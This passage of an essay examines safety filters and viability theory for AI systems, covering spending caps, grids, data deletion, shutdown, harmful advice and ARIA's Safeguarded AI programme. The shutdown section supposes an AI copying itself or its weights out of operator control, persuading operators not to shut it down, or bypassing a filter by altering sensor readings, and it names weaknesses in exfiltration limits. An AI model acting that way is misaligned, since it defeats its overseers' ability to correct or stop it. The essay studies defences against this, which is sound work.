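| Shutdown stays possible | Partly | Not for hidden copies | Not for persuasion | Shut down early | Only on controlled hardware |
| No harmful advice | Only for narrow rules | Rarely | No | Usually, say less | Yes |
| Society keeps control | No | No | No | Unknown | No |

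### A spending cap

AI agents often call a paid language model many times to complete one task. Khan (2026), in *Token Budgets*, collected 63 confirmed incidents from 2023 to 2026 in which agents overran their budgets. The largest loss Khan highlights was about $2,150. Khan looked for projects with such problems, so the catalogue shows that overruns recur but not how common they are.

Many tools check an agent's total spending only after each call, so they can let through one call too many. Suppose an agent with a $10 cap has spent $9.90, and its next call may cost up to $0.50. The tool allows the call because $9.90 is below the cap, and the total may reach $10.40 before the tool stops the agent.

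The alternative is to reserve the worst-case cost before the call. The barrier function is

h = cap − money spent − money reserved,

and the filter refuses any call that would make h negative. At $9.90 it refuses the call. At $9.40 it reserves $0.50 and allows it, and if the call costs only $0.12, it releases the other $0.38. The actual cost acts as a bounded disturbance, and the set h ≥ 0 is robustly invariant.

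Khan tested both approaches on an agent stuck in a retry loop, with a cap of two cents. All five existing tools exceeded the cap in all 30 runs, but reserving the cost first kept spending within it every time. In another test, limiting the number of calls instead of their cost let spending reach 1,395% of the cap. A four-line counter that reserved the cost first was enough to keep a single agent within its cap.

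The guarantee holds only if the worst-case estimate is never too low. Some reasoning models bill for hidden text that the output limit doesn't cover, so a call can cost more than the amount reserved for it. The guarantee also requires the provider to report its charges truthfully and keep its prices stable. Khan's default estimator is cautious and reserves four to six times what calls actually cost, so an agent may have to stop with money left.

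Agents that share a budget can also break the guarantee. If two agents both see $1 left and each starts a call that may cost $0.60, together they can spend $1.20. In Khan's experiment, this race caused an overrun in all 30 runs. Making the agents take turns updating the ledger prevented it every time.

Ray proves which policies a filter of this kind can enforce. The filter checks each action before it takes effect and must never block an action in a sequence that obeys the policy. It can enforce a policy in this way exactly when every violation becomes definite after finitely many actions and the filter has enough memory to recognise it. Daily transfer limits meet this condition, as does a ban on sending anything after the user withdraws permission.

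The theorem assumes that blocking an action has no effect on the outside world. The filter can therefore block everything from any state that has not yet failed and stay safe forever, so the viability kernel is the whole constraint set. This avoids the main difficulty with the car, where refusing to accelerate may come too late. That difficulty returns even for spending if the agent rents a server that costs $2 an hour and takes up to 15 minutes to shut down, because the filter must then keep $0.50 in reserve to pay for the shutdown.

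### A power grid or industrial plant

An AI that runs a chemical reactor or a power grid is closest to the systems for which engineers developed invariant sets. Suppose a reactor must stay below 300 °C, heats up by at most 2 °C a minute, and has emergency cooling that takes five minutes to work. The safety filter must start the cooling before the reactor passes 290 °C. This works because the temperature can be measured and chemistry limits how fast it can rise.

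Designing the fallback takes more thought than it does for a spending cap. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that switching off a self-driving car's controller while it is driving is not safe, so the car needs a backup system that can bring it to a safe state. Ammann describes a main controller, a monitor and a backup controller that engineers certify as one system. On a grid, the backup may have to cut off some customers to prevent a wider blackout. If the specification forbids every local power cut, the viability kernel may be empty.

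Large grids have thousands of state variables, and real ones may lack the special structure that made a proof possible for the network of 13,659 oscillators. A safety proof also applies only if the AI cannot bypass the filter, for example by changing the temperature readings or sending commands over a maintenance connection.

### Irreversible deletion of data

Suppose an AI agent tidies a company's storage and must never destroy the last copy of a protected file. The state is the number of intact copies, and the system fails if that number reaches zero. If one disk may fail before anyone replaces it, the filter should allow a deletion only when at least two other copies remain. One other copy would be enough if copies never failed by themselves. Engineers also have to test the copies, because a backup that nobody can restore doesn't count as intact.

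An agent can destroy a file without a delete command, for example by overwriting it or by encrypting it and losing the key. A filter that looks only for delete commands misses these actions. A safer design has the storage system keep every old version for 30 days, whatever the agent does. The agent then can't destroy anything immediately, but someone has to notice a wrong deletion within those 30 days.

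No useful agent can satisfy "never do anything irreversible", because even sending an email or using electricity for a computation is irreversible. Designers therefore have to list what must remain recoverable. The safe states are those from which the system can restore everything on the list. They form Aubin's capture basin with the restored state as its target.

### Keeping shutdown possible

The safe set for shutdown contains the states in which operators can turn the AI off and the systems it runs would stay safe afterwards. The fallback is to shut the AI down, which only works inside this set, so the filter has to act before the AI leaves it. For instance, the filter should block the AI from copying itself to a computer that the operators don't control.

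A working off switch is only part of the property. If an AI runs a power station and the last engineers who could run the station by hand retire, pressing the switch no longer leads to a safe state, even if the AI did nothing to cause this.

A limit on outgoing data can make it hard to create hidden copies of an AI, which are hard to detect once they exist. If the AI's weights, the numbers that define it, take up a terabyte and no more than a gigabyte can leave the data centre each day, copying them out takes about 1,000 days. Like a spending cap, this limit relies on a running total, in this case of the data sent. But a compressed copy would take less time, and a person could carry a copy out on a disk.

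Dalrymple and colleagues say that some useful goals need no complex specification, including AI hardware that stops after a set time or that operators can switch off remotely. If the hardware runs only when an operator renews its permission every day, a hidden copy of an AI system stops within a day even if nobody knows it exists, unless it is running on ordinary hardware.

The AI might also persuade its operators not to press the shutdown switch, even though the switch still works. No one has a bound on how persuasive a future system could be, so designers can't treat persuasion as a disturbance of known size.

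Marín and Chaudhary apply viability theory directly to the control of AI agents. Their system allows an action if the agent's estimated capacity to act correctly exceeds an estimated bound on unobserved risk by some margin. They describe this rule as a design principle, not a theorem. The risk estimate adds up changes in behaviour, bias between groups of people, and sequences of actions that are harmful only in combination. The claim that these three terms cover the known failures is a conjecture.

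The paper proves that the viability kernel of the controlled agent is never empty, because the controller can always stop the agent. A kernel that contained only stopped agents would satisfy this theorem. That an agent can keep working safely without being stopped remains a hypothesis, which the paper leaves to later work to test empirically. The paper also states a preference for false alarms over missed dangers, yet the rewards it gives for tuning the system penalise a false alarm twice as heavily as a miss. The theorem is of little help for shutdown, since it assumes that stopping always works and is always safe.

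### Harmful advice

Every message from a chatbot can pass through a filter, and saying less is usually a safe fallback. The hard part is defining and detecting failure. Dalrymple and colleagues note that whether advice is harmful can depend on many facts about the world. Forbidding advice that the AI *believes* to be harmful would instead require reading the AI's beliefs, which nobody can do reliably. People also disagree about which borderline cases count as harm.

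A simpler rule can replace the requirement to avoid harm, such as never recommending more than the dose printed on a medicine's label. This rule is easy to check, but the printed dose may still injure someone with liver disease. Dalrymple and colleagues warn that such substitutes can fail when an AI optimises for them, because it may find harmful outputs that satisfy the rule.

The facts needed to check a safety condition may also become available too late. Bensalem, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required*, argue that an agent's safety conditions become checkable at different stages. Before a care robot sets off, a filter can check whether its plan respects residents' rest hours. Checking whether a room is closed for a medical procedure requires current observations, and checking whether the robot is moving safely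 is possible only while it moves. A chatbot often has only the text to go on, so it can't observe physical facts such as the metal bowl in the user's kitchen.

A filter for advice must therefore rely on a judge that makes mistakes. Ray shows that, for a fixed kind of request and fixed information, each rate of missed violations has a lowest possible rate of wrongly blocked messages. Combining several judges that use the same information can't get below this limit. Calibration on past violations can guarantee a low miss rate, but sometimes only by blocking everything, and the guarantee may fail when attackers change their wording.

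Some narrow rules come much closer to meeting the premises. If a user reports a nut allergy, a program can compare a recipe's ingredients with a list of nuts before the chatbot sends it, but the program can't check whether the user buys a different brand.

### Society's loss of control

Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, define control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them. By this definition, people can lose control without any AI gaining it, for example if AI disrupts the food supply. Control is also a matter of degree, and it depends on who is exercising it and over what. The same change may give a government more control and its citizens less.

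So there is no agreed failure set, and the other premises are no easier to meet. Nobody can measure the state of a society in enough detail to predict its future, or bound its response to new AI systems. Many developers and users act independently, so their actions don't all pass through one filter. A society that depends on AI may also have no safe way to stop using it.

Parts of the problem can be written as checkable requirements. For example, a city could require that its staff always be able to run the water supply by hand for 30 days, and check this with regular drills. Such requirements would protect particular services, but nobody could prove that meeting all of them keeps society in control.

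### Can anyone model the world well enough?

Critics of guaranteed safe AI, such as Andrew Dickson in 2024, argue that nobody can model the world well enough for its safety proofs to mean much. A proof about a model applies to reality only if the model is right. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that better physics would not be enough, because whether a molecule is toxic, for example, also depends on facts about human cells that physical laws alone don't supply. They also doubt that a model of human behaviour can be both understandable and highly accurate.

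One reply is that a model can include its own uncertainty by listing everything a person might do, rather than predicting what they will do. The verifier then requires safety in every case. As with disturbances in robust control, the bounds must be wide enough to include what actually happens, but bounds that wide may leave no safe set.

Dalrymple and colleagues also give a formula for the effect of model error. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a policy proved safe in the model for n steps is safe in reality with probability at least

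(1 − ε)ⁿ.

For ε = 0.001 and n = 1,000, this lower bound on the chance of safety is only 37%. An agent that acts once a second takes 1,000 steps in 17 minutes. To guarantee 99% over the same number of steps, ε must be about 0.00001. Showing this with 95% confidence requires about 300,000 independent test steps without an error, under the same conditions as in use. The true chance of safety may be much higher than the bound, since many errors do no harm. But an AI that searches for plans that look good in the model may also tend to choose plans where the model is wrong, which makes errors more frequent than in tests.

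Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that an AI able to carry out complicated, dangerous plans reliably would show that accurate world models are possible. This is only partly convincing, because a proof of safety has to cover every route to failure, which requires a more complete model than predicting that one plan will succeed. An AI can also cause harm by accident, without an accurate world model.

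Their most general reply is that every safety method relies on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit. That is a real advantage, because outsiders can read and challenge an assumption such as a limit on braking force. But the reply doesn't show that anyone can find assumptions that are both true and strong enough for a proof. The critics' objection is weak for a spending cap, where the model only has to add up entries in a ledger, but strong for a proof that advice is harmless.

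A monitor can also switch to a backup when the model's predictions fail, provided a safe retreat is still possible, as it was for the quadrotor near the fan.

### What AI-written proofs change

In November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, used the company's AI system Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers (*Understanding AI*, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, 2026). The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, far too many for a person to check by hand. In *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the Lean and Mathlib communities report that they certified it as correct the next day, after several independent checks.

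This suggests that finding proofs may soon stop being the main obstacle to verifying AI systems. Ammann notes that the effort required used to grow steeply with the size of the system. AI systems can now search for proofs while a small, trusted program checks them, as with the barrier certificates in *LLM2Cert*.

But the Riemann hypothesis is an unusually favourable case. Its statement is short, mathematicians have long agreed on what it means, and it isn't about the physical world. For a power station, engineers have to write the specification and the model themselves, and either may be wrong. If Lean certified the car's envelope assuming dry brakes, the car could still hit the wall on a wet road. And if the viability kernel is empty, a better prover won't help, because no safe controller exists.

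AI can also help with the model and specification. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest it could write candidate models as readable programs, or find cases where two proposed specifications conflict. People would still have to choose the specification, and only measurements can show whether a model fits the world. Ammann expects that as AI does more of the proving, trust will come to depend on the specifications and assumptions, which people will have to examine carefully.

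### ARIA's change of aims

ARIA, the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, has put £59 million into a programme to develop these ideas. *Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024), the original plan, centred on a "gatekeeper", an AI that would model the consequences of another AI's actions and keep them within agreed limits. The programme was to demonstrate this in at least one area, such as balancing an electricity grid or managing supply chains. Dalrymple hoped that success would persuade countries to use the most powerful AI only inside systems with quantitative safety guarantees.

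ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (November 2025) announced that the Safeguarded AI programme would stop investing in specialised AI systems to use its tools, because general AI had advanced quickly. ARIA moved the £18 million set aside for those systems to the tools, which help people and AI agents write models and check proofs. It later cancelled a planned funding call for applications in physical systems and made cybersecurity the priority. In the updated plan of May 2026, Ammann, who succeeded Dalrymple as director, adds that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely. The programme now aims to make society more resilient instead.

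As a further reason, ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page says that events have disproved the hypothesis that dangerous AI might not become openly available. This matters for the premise that every action passes through the filter. A gatekeeper can control the AI in one power station, but it has no effect on a similar AI that someone else runs without a gatekeeper.

Cybersecurity suits proofs better than most physical applications because a program's state is stored in memory and its language has exact rules. Ammann cites an earlier American programme in which verified software, including the core of an operating system, withstood sustained attacks by testers on real systems, one of them a helicopter. ARIA is now spending £22 million on eight projects to test whether AI can produce such proofs for software and hardware in everyday use, including code that runs on millions of Android devices. Ammann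 still intends to address physical systems such as energy and transport networks when the tools are more mature.
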